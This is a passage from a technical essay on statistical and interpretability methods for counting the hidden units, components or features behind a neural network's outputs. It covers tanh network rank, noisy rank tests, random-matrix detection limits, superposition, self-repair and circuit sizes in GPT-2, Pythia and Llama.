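### The fewest neurons that compute a function

Even perfect measurements cannot reveal neurons beyond the number needed to compute the function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the rank of a parameter, meaning the full list of a network's weights and biases, as the smallest number of hidden units that can compute exactly the same function. In a linear network without biases, this rank is the ordinary rank of a matrix, but in a nonlinear network it can exceed the number of inputs and outputs.

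The paper studies tanh networks with one hidden layer. Consider one with a single input and six units:

| Unit | Contribution to the output | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tanh(x + 1) | merges with unit 2 |
| 2 | 3 tanh(x + 1) | merges with unit 1 |
| 3 | 4 tanh(0.5) | becomes part of the output bias |
| 4 | tanh(2x) | cancels unit 5 |
| 5 | tanh(−2x) | cancels unit 4 |
| 6 | −tanh(3x − 1) | remains |

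The sum is 5 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 1) + 1.85, so the rank of this parameter is 2. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network of this kind can lose a unit without changing its function only if one of four conditions holds: a unit has an output weight of zero, a unit has input weights of zero, two units have the same input weights and bias, or two units have exactly opposite input weights and biases. Given the weights, Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm checks all four conditions and finds the rank in time proportional to h·log h.

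The six-unit network and its two-unit version give the same output for every input, so no black-box method can tell them apart. The duplicate units resemble the symmetric nodes in Porfiri's path, except that removing one duplicate and adjusting another leaves the function unchanged. The rank of the Hessians cannot exceed the rank of the parameter, because the factorisation applies equally to the smallest network that computes f. It can be lower, as in this example, where the Hessians have rank 1 because there is only one input, although the function needs two units.

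### Networks close to a smaller one

Exact duplicates and exact cancellations almost never occur in randomly chosen weights. A network with two nearly identical neurons therefore usually has a full count, even if one of them hardly matters. Farrugia-Roberts addresses this with the proximate rank, the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight and bias by at most ε.

A fast greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on the proximate rank by grouping units with similar input weights and biases. The bound can depend on the order of the units. Suppose three units have input weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, equal biases and output weights of 1, and let ε be 0.1. If the algorithm starts with the first unit, it groups the second with it but not the third, which gives a bound of 2. The proximate rank is 1, because moving the first and third weights to 1.1 would merge all three units.

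Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. In the proof, each unit is a point in a plane, with its input weight and bias as coordinates. Merging units then amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side 2ε as possible. This covering problem can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem.

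The proof concerns the worst case, and typical networks may be much easier to analyse. Farrugia-Roberts cites experiments by Casper and colleagues (2021), who found many units with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them with little loss of performance. The proximate rank may also be higher than the number of units a behaviour requires, since a smaller network with very different weights can compute almost the same function.

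A lower bound for approximate copies is easier to compute. Suppose the 51st singular value of a matrix of measured Hessians is 0.2. The corresponding matrix for any network with one hidden layer of 50 smooth neurons has rank at most 50, so the largest singular value of the difference between the two matrices is at least 0.2. This rules out every 50-neuron network whose second derivatives are closer than that, without searching through possible networks. It does not rule out a smaller network with similar outputs, because a small difference in outputs can have large second derivatives. For example, 0.001·sin(100x) never exceeds 0.001, but its second derivative reaches 10.

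## Finding the rank in noisy data

A 51st singular value of 0.2 rules out a close copy with 50 neurons only if measurement error did not produce that value. An investigator records M + E, where M has rank h and E contains the errors. If the errors vary randomly and continuously, M + E almost always has full rank, because a linear relation among its rows would require the errors to cancel exactly. With 1,000 outputs and at least 1,000 queries, the recorded matrix has rank 1,000 whether the system has one hidden component or 500.

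To count components in noisy data, the investigator needs a cut-off for the singular values. Suppose noise alone produces singular values up to 5. A cut-off of 5 removes the noise but also removes any component with a singular value of 1. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps that component but also lets in a lot of noise. Noise therefore hides weak components completely, as well as making the count less certain.

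### Which errors averaging reduces

| Source of error | Example | Repeating the same queries | Adding new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | A score with two decimals | No effect | Helps if the rounding errors are independent |
| Sampling of outputs | A probability estimated from the tokens a model picks | Error falls as 1/√(repeats) | Helps |
| Finite number of queries | A covariance estimated from 1,000 prompts | No effect | Error falls as 1/√(queries) |
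| Noise inside the system | Random disturbances of the hidden state | Helps in a linear system that restarts from the same state | Does not remove disturbances that several outputs share |

Repeating a query does not reduce rounding error when the system returns the same rounded number every time. If the output fluctuates by more than the rounding step before it is rounded, averaging the repeated answers recovers some of the lost digits.

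Noise inside the system is the hardest to deal with. A disturbance that reaches several outputs adds to their covariances exactly as a latent common cause does, so more samples make it stand out more. In a linear system, the average of many runs from the same starting state follows the noise-free equations. But averaging also removes any hidden component that varies at random from run to run, which may be the component the investigator wants to count.

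### Testing a tetrad difference

Statistical tests replace the cut-off with a stated error rate. A classic test of the null hypothesis that a tetrad difference is zero uses a formula for the difference's sampling variance that John Wishart published in 1928. The test statistic is the sample tetrad difference divided by its estimated standard deviation. Under the null hypothesis, it approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects the hypothesis at the 5 percent level when the statistic is beyond ±1.96.

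For normally distributed data and a large number of samples n, the variance under the null hypothesis is approximately

(D₁₂ · D₃₄ − D₁₂₃₄) / n,

where D₁₂ is the determinant of the covariance matrix of tests 1 and 2, and the other two determinants are for tests 3 and 4 and for all four tests. In the example with a second factor on tests 1 and 3, the true tetrad difference is 0.072 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.52/√n. With 1,000 samples the difference is about 4.4 standard deviations from zero. With 100 samples it is only about 1.4, so an investigator would usually miss the second factor.

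Drton, Massam and Olkin (2008), in *Moments of Minors of Wishart Matrices*, extended the formula to larger determinants, making it possible to test for more than one factor. They applied it to six body measurements of 305 fifteen-year-old girls. The rows of the covariance block were height, arm span and forearm length, and the columns were weight, chest girth and chest width. The determinant of this 3 × 3 block is zero if its rank is at most 2. If the true determinant were zero, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) would be 0.42, so two factors may be enough to link the two groups. Swapping forearm length and chest width lowered the p-value to 0.0034, strong evidence that the new block has rank 3.

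The normal approximation fails if all four covariances in the tetrad are zero. The tetrad difference is a difference of products, so a small change in any one covariance then has no effect on it. A common version of the test, the Wald test, squares the statistic and estimates the variance from first derivatives. In *Wald tests of singular hypotheses*, Drton and Xiao (2013) derived its exact large-sample distribution when all four covariances are zero. By their formula, a test at the 5 percent level rejects only about once in 4,000 samples. The test behaves almost the same way when the outputs are weakly correlated, so it can easily miss weak components.

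### Canonical correlations

A more general test uses canonical correlation analysis and covers blocks of any size. The analysis finds a weighted sum of each group of outputs so that the two sums have the highest possible correlation, r₁. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The number of nonzero canonical correlations equals the rank of the covariance block. Unlike the block's singular values, these correlations do not depend on the units of measurement.

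Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization*, describe the standard test. The null hypothesis is that the block between P outputs and Q outputs has rank at most k. With N samples, the statistic is

λ_k = −(N − (P + Q + 3)/2) · ln[ (1 − r²_{k+1}) · (1 − r²_{k+2}) · … ],

where the product runs over all the canonical correlations after the first k. If the rank is k, λ_k approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (P − k)(Q − k) degrees of freedom.

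In the example with two factors, the second canonical correlation is 0.14. With 1,000 samples, λ₁ is about 20, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84, so the test rejects a rank of 1. With 100 samples, λ₁ is about 1.9, so the test does not reject it. This test and Wishart's thus lead to the same conclusion for a 2 × 2 block.

The chi-square approximation assumes independent samples from a normal distribution and many more samples than outputs. If the number of samples N is smaller than the total number of outputs P + Q, some canonical correlations equal 1 regardless of the system. With 600 outputs in each group and 1,000 samples, at least 200 of the correlations equal 1.

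### Outputs in ordered categories

Many outputs take only a few ordered values, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". Dong, Ng and colleagues assume that a continuous, normally distributed variable lies behind each answer, and they test the rank of the covariance block between those variables. Treating the category numbers as measurements can give a different rank. In their example, the block has rank 1 for the continuous variables but rank 3 for the category numbers, so an investigator using the category numbers would report two factors that do not exist, even with infinitely many samples.

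The standard test also fails when it uses maximum likelihood estimates of the correlations of the continuous variables. These estimates are noisier than the chi-square distribution allows for, so most p-values are close to zero and the test rejects almost everything.

The paper instead estimates the distribution of the statistic by shuffling. If the rank is at most k, the canonical variables (the weighted sums) after the first k are independent between the two groups. Shuffling the samples of one group relative to the other then leaves their distribution unchanged. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the unshuffled data. Weighted sums of categories are not meaningful, so the method shuffles the categories themselves, estimates the correlations again and applies the weights to the new estimates.

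In 3,000 simulated trials at each sample size, with some variables split into three categories, the new test wrongly rejected close to the intended 5 percent of true null hypotheses. Both simpler approaches had far higher error rates. The team also used the test in the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal links between measured variables. The algorithm's F1 score rose from 0.84 with 500 samples to 0.96 with 2,000 when it used the new test, but fell from 0.81 to 0.78 when it used an ordinary correlation test, because more data made that test's wrong assumption more harmful.

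The choice of test also affects the results for the personality questionnaire. The standard test, applied to category numbers, gave such small p-values that the team had to set the significance level to about 10⁻¹⁰ to find any structure. With the new test, the same search algorithm found two latent variables behind six neuroticism items. The new test still requires the user to specify the shape of the underlying distribution, since the categories alone do not determine it.

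### Thousands of tests in one search

Fifteen outputs form 1,365 groups of four. Each group has two independent tetrad differences, which makes 2,730 in total. If a single factor explains all the outputs, testing each difference at the 5 percent level will produce about 137 false rejections. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes the usual correction, which divides the significance level by the number of constraints. This raises the rejection threshold from 1.96 to about 4.3 standard deviations. An even chance of detecting the same nonzero tetrad difference then takes nearly five times as many samples. In the two-factor example, the required sample size rises from 200 to about 940.

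*Testing Many and Possibly Singular Polynomial Constraints* (Sturma, Drton and Leung, 2022) tests all 2,730 constraints at once. The null hypothesis is that every tetrad difference is zero, and the statistic is the largest standardised difference. Any two samples give a rough, unbiased estimate of each tetrad difference. The usual estimate averages over all pairs of samples, but its variance nearly vanishes when the covariances are near zero. Sturma, Drton and Leung instead average over a random selection of pairs, about twice as many pairs as samples, which adds variance that does not vanish. This makes the estimate noisier but keeps its distribution close to normal, and they simulate that distribution to find the threshold.

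In a test on simulated one-factor data with covariances close to zero, the method produced 5,000 p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when the null hypothesis is true. The p-values from the average over all pairs and from a likelihood ratio test were not evenly spread. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that one factor is not enough and gives no estimate of how many there are.

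A structure search also has the opposite problem, because it treats a failure to reject as evidence of low rank. A stricter significance level reduces false rejections but makes the algorithm more likely to miss a weak latent and merge two groups. Mistakes can spread because the algorithm uses the latents it has already placed to compute later ranks. The 2023 algorithm of Dong and colleagues works this way, and its F1 score on general graphs fell from 0.80 with 10,000 samples to 0.66 with 2,000.

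### The detection limit

For data with many outputs, random matrix theory predicts how large the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix tend to get from noise alone. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and it serves as the test statistic. The null hypothesis is that the outputs contain only independent noise of equal, known variance.

With p outputs, n samples and noise of variance 1, every true eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix is 1. But by the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues spread between about (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². With 1,000 outputs and 4,000 samples, √(p/n) is 0.5, so the noise eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

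Now add a hidden component that raises the variance along one direction by θ. In large data sets, it produces a separate eigenvalue only if θ is above √(p/n), and the eigenvalue is then close to

(1 + θ) · (1 + p/(nθ)).

A component with θ = 1 produces an eigenvalue of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, just above the noise. At θ = 0.5 the formula gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues. A weaker component still adds variance but produces no separate eigenvalue.

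| Samples (1,000 outputs) | Largest noise eigenvalue | Weakest detectable θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 1.21 | 0.1 |

Halving the limit takes four times as many samples. The logit spectra that had not saturated at NightVision's largest budget may reflect a similar limit, with rounding as the noise. Extra outputs also help if they all respond to the component. If the component adds equal variance to every output, that variance must exceed 1/√(pn), or 0.0005 in the main example, for the component to be detectable.

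The limit arises because the investigator doesn't know the component's direction. A component with θ = 0.4 raises the variance along its direction from 1 to 1.4. If the investigator knew that direction, 4,000 samples would be enough to detect the component, because they would measure the variance to within about 0.03. When the direction is unknown, the component has to stand out from the largest variance that noise produces in any direction.

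The threshold fails if the noise does not match the assumptions. For example, a single output with noise of variance 3 instead of 1 produces an eigenvalue of about 3.4, which looks like a hidden component. Correlated samples cause larger errors. If the 4,000 samples are really 1,000 independent samples, each recorded four times, the sample covariance matrix is the same as for 1,000 samples, so its noise eigenvalues reach 4. About 144 of them exceed 2.25, and an investigator who assumed all 4,000 samples were independent would report about 144 components in pure noise. Outputs from successive positions in the same text could cause a milder version of this error.

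### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, uses simulation to estimate how large the eigenvalues would be from noise alone. The analyst generates many random data sets with as many outputs and samples as the real one, often by shuffling each output's values separately. These data sets represent the null hypothesis that the outputs are independent. The analyst compares the largest eigenvalue of the real correlation matrix with, say, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from the random data sets, then the second with the second, and stops at the first one that is not above its threshold.

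Shuffling preserves the distribution of each output, so the method does not need normally distributed data. But random data sets with no components match the null hypothesis only for the first eigenvalue. Once the data contain one real component, these random data sets are the wrong standard for the second eigenvalue.

Suppose there are 1,000 outputs, each scaled to variance 1, and a strong component accounts for half the variance of each. The remaining noise has variance 0.5, so with 4,000 samples its eigenvalues end near 1.13. Shuffling keeps each output's variance at 1, so the shuffled data have eigenvalues up to about 2.25. To pass that threshold, a second component must be more than six times as strong as the detection limit requires. Parallel analysis can therefore miss real but weaker components when one component is strong. Removing each component before computing the next threshold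 reduces the problem. Parallel analysis also treats any noise shared by several outputs as a component, as does the threshold from random matrix theory.

### One measured variable

Noise and rounding matter most when there are few sensors. In *Revealing system dimension from single-variable time series*, Börner, Haehne and colleagues (2023) showed that the derivation of the detection matrix also holds for a single sensor. If the system is observable from that sensor, N runs of N time points each are in principle enough to find all N state variables, however large N is.

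In simulations of random linear networks, measuring one variable in 25 runs of 25 time points and reading the rank from the largest gap gave a reliable count up to about 18 variables. Recording precision set this limit, and the largest size recovered in at least 95 percent of networks grew roughly in proportion to the number of decimals. Counting twice as many variables therefore takes about twice as many decimals, and going from four decimals to eight means measuring 10,000 times more precisely. Once there were at least as many runs as variables, extra runs often made no difference. Random noise inside the system had an effect similar to that of rounding, but stronger.

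A likely explanation is that the output of a linear system is a sum of N patterns, most of which decay over time. A single sensor records only their sum, and similar patterns are hard to tell apart, so the smallest singular values soon fall below the rounding error. More sensors give each pattern a different set of weights, which makes the patterns easier to separate.

The best results came from a nonlinear system, a network of weakly coupled oscillators. One variable was enough to count 100 units fairly reliably, using runs that started about 0.000001 apart. Stronger coupling made the count less reliable and sometimes too high. The team tried many time steps and kept the highest estimate, which works if errors only lower the count. With strong coupling, this could select an overestimate, so the result was not a safe lower bound. Börner suggests small biological networks as a possible first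 application to real systems in AIP's *Revealing Structural Information about Complex Systems from Minimal Data* (2023).

### Lower and upper confidence bounds

An estimated rank is a lower bound at 95 percent confidence if the estimation procedure exceeds the true rank at most 5 percent of the time. The canonical correlation test can provide such a bound if the investigator tests whether the rank is at most 0, then at most 1, and so on, and reports the first value that the test does not reject. This procedure reports more than the true rank h only if it rejects the true hypothesis that the rank is at most h. That happens at most 5 percent of the time if the test's actual error rate is no more than 5 percent, so the sequence needs no correction for multiple tests.

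A bound on the noise also gives a lower bound on the rank. Adding noise to a matrix of rank h leaves at most h singular values above the largest singular value of the noise. For a p × n matrix of independent normal noise with variance 1, this largest value is below √p + √n + 2.45 with a probability of at least 95 percent. With 1,000 outputs and 4,000 samples, the threshold is 97.3, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 2.37. If 12 eigenvalues exceed 2.37, the rank is at least 12 at 95 percent confidence.

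This guarantee holds only if the noise level is correct and the errors are independent. The largest-gap rule has no stated error rate, and neither does the bootstrap threshold that Li and colleagues use for the cross-Hessian. The bound applies to the rank of the noise-free matrix, and it limits the number of hidden components only if the outputs obey the factorisation.

No similar procedure gives a useful upper bound. If a system has 12 components and we add 100 more, each so weak that it changes the outputs by a billionth of the noise, the data stay practically the same, so no test can tell the two systems apart. An upper bound that holds for both must be at least 112 nearly every time, even when the true number is 12. The same argument works for any number of extra components up to the size of the matrix.

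An upper bound therefore needs an assumption about the weakest component. If every component in the example has a θ of at least 1, each should produce an eigenvalue of about 2.5 or more, with a typical error of 0.04. A thirteenth component's eigenvalue would almost certainly exceed 2.37, so the investigator can conclude that there are exactly 12 components. Without that assumption, the data support only the narrower claim that at most 12 components have a θ of 1 or more. More samples lower the minimum θ for which such a claim is possible, but never to zero.

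## From a rank to the components behind a behaviour

The confidence bounds in the previous section apply to the rank of a matrix, but an investigator studying a language model usually wants to know how many of its hidden components produce a certain behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb. In this section, the hidden components are the attention heads and neurons of a transformer. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one.

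### The residual stream as a bottleneck

For each token, a transformer keeps a vector of d numbers called the residual stream, where d is the model's width. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then adds to it. Heads compute vectors from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and add them to the current stream. Each neuron computes its activation from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Leaving out constant terms, the final vector at the last token of a prompt is therefore

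h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here e is the embedding, the o's are the outputs of the heads, a_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j is its fixed output vector. The model normalises h and multiplies it by the matrix W to get the logits.

Heads and neurons at earlier tokens also affect the next token, but only through heads that add to the last token's stream. Every effect on the next token therefore passes through the d numbers in h. These numbers are the separating set, so no linear rank test on the logits can give a result above d.

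GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Carlini and colleagues measured a rank of 757 for its logits. That is about one forty-ninth of the number of neurons and about five times the number of heads, so the rank isn't a lower bound on the number of heads.

The rank isn't a lower bound on the number of neurons either. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the embedding of the last token directly by W. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, enough for their embeddings to span all 768 dimensions. Prompts with enough different last tokens could therefore produce a rank of 768 even though the model has no heads or neurons. In large trained models, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, so many of the singular values from embeddings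 alone might be small, though they would still count towards the exact rank.

An investigator can remove this problem by ending every prompt with the same token at the same position, which makes e constant. In GPT-2 Small, the output of one head varies in at most 64 dimensions and the output of one neuron in at most one. The constant terms before and after normalisation add at most two more. If H heads and N neurons have outputs that vary between the prompts, then

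rank ≤ 64H + N + 2.

A rank of 757 from such prompts would prove that at least 12 components are active in this sense, because 12 heads could produce a rank that high and 11 could not. This lower bound is valid but weak for a model with 37,008 components.

### Prompts for a single behaviour

The investigator could also send only prompts that trigger the behaviour of interest. The rank then falls to the number of dimensions in which the final vectors vary across those prompts. This number depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the model.

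In a task called indirect-object identification, the prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such prompts from 12 templates and 149 names. If the final vector depended only on the answer, the rank could be as high as 149 with 149 possible answers but at most 2 with two possible answers, even though the same heads could produce the answer in both cases.

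Many studies reduce a behaviour to one number, such as the difference between the logits of "is" and "are". A table of its values has only one row, so its rank is at most 1 no matter how many components contribute to the behaviour.

### Reading some of the activations

Grey-box access may let an investigator read some activations, and reading even one can be very informative. He and colleagues constructed two small systems with the same output probabilities for every input. One passes the signal through three hidden units in parallel, and the other through a single hidden unit. Trials that record only the input and this output cannot tell the systems apart, however many are run. Recording one hidden unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

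This comparison had only two candidates, and counting an unknown number of components is harder. In rank methods, activations that the investigator can read serve as extra measured variables. Dong and colleagues' algorithm allows a separating set to include measured variables, and the number of hidden variables in the set is the rank minus the number of measured ones. Equivalently, the investigator can predict the logits from the measured activations by linear regression and compute the rank of the errors.

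Suppose all prompts to GPT-2 Small end in the same token, and the investigator can read every head's output and the activations of 10,000 neurons. The other 26,864 neurons can span all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, but the estimate of their number cannot exceed 768. The estimate can be correct only if at most 768 neurons are unread, so the investigator would have to read about 98 percent of all neurons. This calculation ignores the final normalisation. The regression also needs more prompts than there are measured activations.

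*On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a recurrent network with n ReLU neurons is observable only if the investigator reads at least n/2 of them. In Porfiri's homogeneous linear networks, reading less than 10 percent of the nodes was enough. The difference probably arises because ReLU turns every negative input into zero, which can make different states indistinguishable. The network is linear near a run in which all neurons stay active, so a count based on small disturbances of that run might need fewer readings.

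### Superposition

Some researchers would rather count features than neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. One example is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so features interfere with one another.

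*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation vector is the sum of their directions. Projecting it onto the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature adds cos 72° = 0.31. Such errors are tolerable if few features are active at once, and a nonlinear step in the network can suppress small errors.

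The rank misses three of the five features. If all five vary independently and by the same amount, the covariance matrix of the activations has two equal eigenvalues, just as it would for two independent variables of equal strength. The five features affect the outputs only through these two dimensions, just as 100 variables acted through three in the earlier example. A layer can therefore have more features than dimensions.

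Sparsity can reveal features that the rank misses. If only one of the five features is active at a time, the activation vectors lie on five rays from the origin. An invertible linear mixture turns these into five other rays, so an investigator could in principle count them from logits alone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) connects superposition with compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Dictionary learning applies the same idea to networks by looking for many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

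These methods do not determine the number of features, because the analyst usually chooses the size of the dictionary in advance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries with eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and noted that learned features can split into several or absorb one another.

### Self-repair and counterweights

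The most direct way to find the components behind a behaviour is to remove components and see what changes, but others may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall made another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads and to ordinary text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

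Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of this compensation is present before anything is removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the score that separates the two answers. They moved these core neurons' activations in steps from their values for a true statement to their values for a matching false one, or the reverse. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the score.

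For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the change in the core neurons. Of these, 52 were counterweights, meaning they opposed the core neurons' signal even in the unmodified model. Removing the core neurons also removes this opposition, so the score falls less than expected. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the team had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, they tested ten heads from the known circuit for indirect-object identification. Seven followed the same linear rule, and all seven were counterweights.

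Counterweights make rank faithfulness less plausible. If a counterweight exactly cancelled a neuron's effect on every logit, the neuron would disappear from the rank, as X did when its two effects on Z cancelled. Ahmad and colleagues measured only partial cancellation, and only for a single score, so their result does not establish such a case. But even partial cancellation makes a component much harder to detect. If a counterweight removes 90 percent of a component's effect, the component adds only a hundredth as much variance. By the detection limit from the previous section, finding a component among 1,000 outputs takes more than 1,000 samples when θ = 1 and more than 10 million when θ = 0.01.

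A counterweight can also lower the count without cancelling anything. Suppose a core neuron has activation a and output vector w, and a later neuron has activation ga + c and output vector v, where g and c are constants. Together they add a(w + gv) + cv to the stream. Since cv is constant, this sum varies in only one dimension, although two neurons produce it.

### Direct counts in open models

In open models, researchers can count components directly by looking for a small set, called a circuit, that is sufficient for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the difference between the logits of the plural and singular verbs on pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". They estimated each neuron's influence on this difference from 300 pairs. They then kept the most influential neurons, set the others to their average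 activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

Their measure of success is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is the average logit difference, and "empty" means that all neurons have their average activations. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty one and 3.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is 95 percent. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 100 percent.

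The model has 458,752 neurons, so the circuit contains about 0.04 percent of them. The circuit is much smaller than the model's width of 4,096, so a rank equal to the width would greatly overstate how many neurons this behaviour needs. However, the attention heads kept running normally, and a neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice.

Circuit size depends heavily on the choice of unit. When Arora and colleagues repeated the search using the entries of each feed-forward layer's output vector as units instead of its neurons, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. Each entry is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, so the effect of a few neurons spreads over many entries.

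He and colleagues counted heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. The swap succeeded if the model then scored the second prompt's answer higher than the original one. No single head or pair among the 144 heads succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but a set of three did. Five other models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, each needed two heads. All six models were about 99 percent accurate on the task.

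Three heads are enough to move the answer to the end of the prompt, but not to compute it. The outputs the team swapped in came from a full run of the model, so they already depended on what earlier heads and neurons had computed. This helps explain why Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads for the same behaviour in the same model.

The number of heads can also change without much change in the outputs. A study by He and colleagues followed one training run of Pythia-160m, a small open model. From step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed between 94 and 100 percent, while the smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size 12 times, ranging from one to five.

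The required accuracy matters as well. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They are in six different layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total. The team kept these six and four others that are important for many kinds of text, and set all other neurons in those layers to zero. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.053. Removing just the six neurons raised it to 4.99.

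They then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, always keeping the four general neurons.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| The strongest one | 0.68 |
| The strongest one and a second | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The behaviour needs one neuron if a divergence of 1 is acceptable and two if the limit is 0.1. Removing any one of the six neurons leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher who removed them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some groups like this repeatedly reinforce one or two directions across layers. Six neurons that all add to the same direction would contribute only one to the rank.

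Small groups of this kind may also be unusual. The search covered groups of up to 128 neurons across the model. For 10.3 percent of new prompts, it found a group that could replace all the neurons in at least one layer, compared with 3 percent for a control with shuffled groups.

Sufficient sets are not unique either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Repeated searches on the same model found different sets of connections that performed the same computation. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of the selected components rather than only the selected connections. Like Farrugia-Roberts's minimum equivalent networks, these circuits show how few parts could perform the task, which may be fewer than normally contribute to it.

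### A test with hidden activations

The obvious way to test latent-variable methods is to hide the activations of a known network and try to recover how many there were. No one appears to have published such a test on a trained language model.

The closest is a simulation by Hoang, Jo and Periwal (2019), in *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks*. They simulated 100 units that each switch randomly between −1 and 1, with probabilities that depend on a weighted sum of all the units one step earlier. They hid 10, 20, 30 or 40 of the units and recorded the others for 40,000 steps. For each possible number of hidden units, their algorithm guesses the hidden states, fits the weights, updates the states and repeats. It then chooses the number that minimises

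D = D_v · (1 + N_h/N_v),

where D_v is the prediction error on the visible units, and N_h and N_v are the numbers of hidden and visible units. The second factor penalises extra hidden units.

The minimum was at the right number in all four cases. But the algorithm required the exact form of the equations, and used model fitting instead of a rank. Hoang and colleagues also applied it to the 80 most active neurons in a recording from a salamander retina, and estimated that there were four hidden neurons. A retina has far more than 84 neurons, so the estimate of four is better understood as the number of extra variables that improved the predictions.

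Tests on causal benchmarks were less encouraging. *FoundCause* (2026) hid 15 percent of the variables in 14 benchmark data sets and used three methods to find pairs of visible variables with a hidden common cause, but all three scored low. It repeated the analysis for two of the methods with the common causes visible, and on average the results did not distinguish hidden causes from visible ones.

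A test on language models could use the ten versions of Pythia-160m that He and colleagues analysed. The versions differ only in their random seed, and all have an accuracy of 91 to 99 percent on the indirect-object task. Two of them need one head to carry the answer, four need two, and three need three. In the last one, the smallest set found has five. The test would have four steps:

1. One team sends all ten models the same prompts, which have equal length and end in the same token. It records every activation and gives a second team only the logits.
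2. The second team estimates the number of heads for each model without knowing the circuit sizes.
3. The first team reveals the activations of 10, 50, 90 and finally 99 percent of the neurons, together with all head outputs. The second team estimates how many neurons remain hidden at each stage.
4. The first team replaces the direct contributions of all heads and all but k neurons to the final vector with their averages, so that exactly k neurons still vary. It recomputes the logits for k = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the second team estimates k.

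The theory clearly predicts the results of the last two steps. Pythia-160m has the same width and number of neurons as GPT-2 Small, so the estimate in the third step should stay at or below 768 until the first team has revealed about 98 percent of the neurons. In the fourth step, the rank should be within two of k when k is 10 or 100, provided the logits are precise enough, and about 768 when k is 1,000 or 10,000. The theory makes no such prediction for the second step. If the estimates there do not rise with the number of heads, the method is probably measuring how much the answers vary, which is nearly the same for all ten models.
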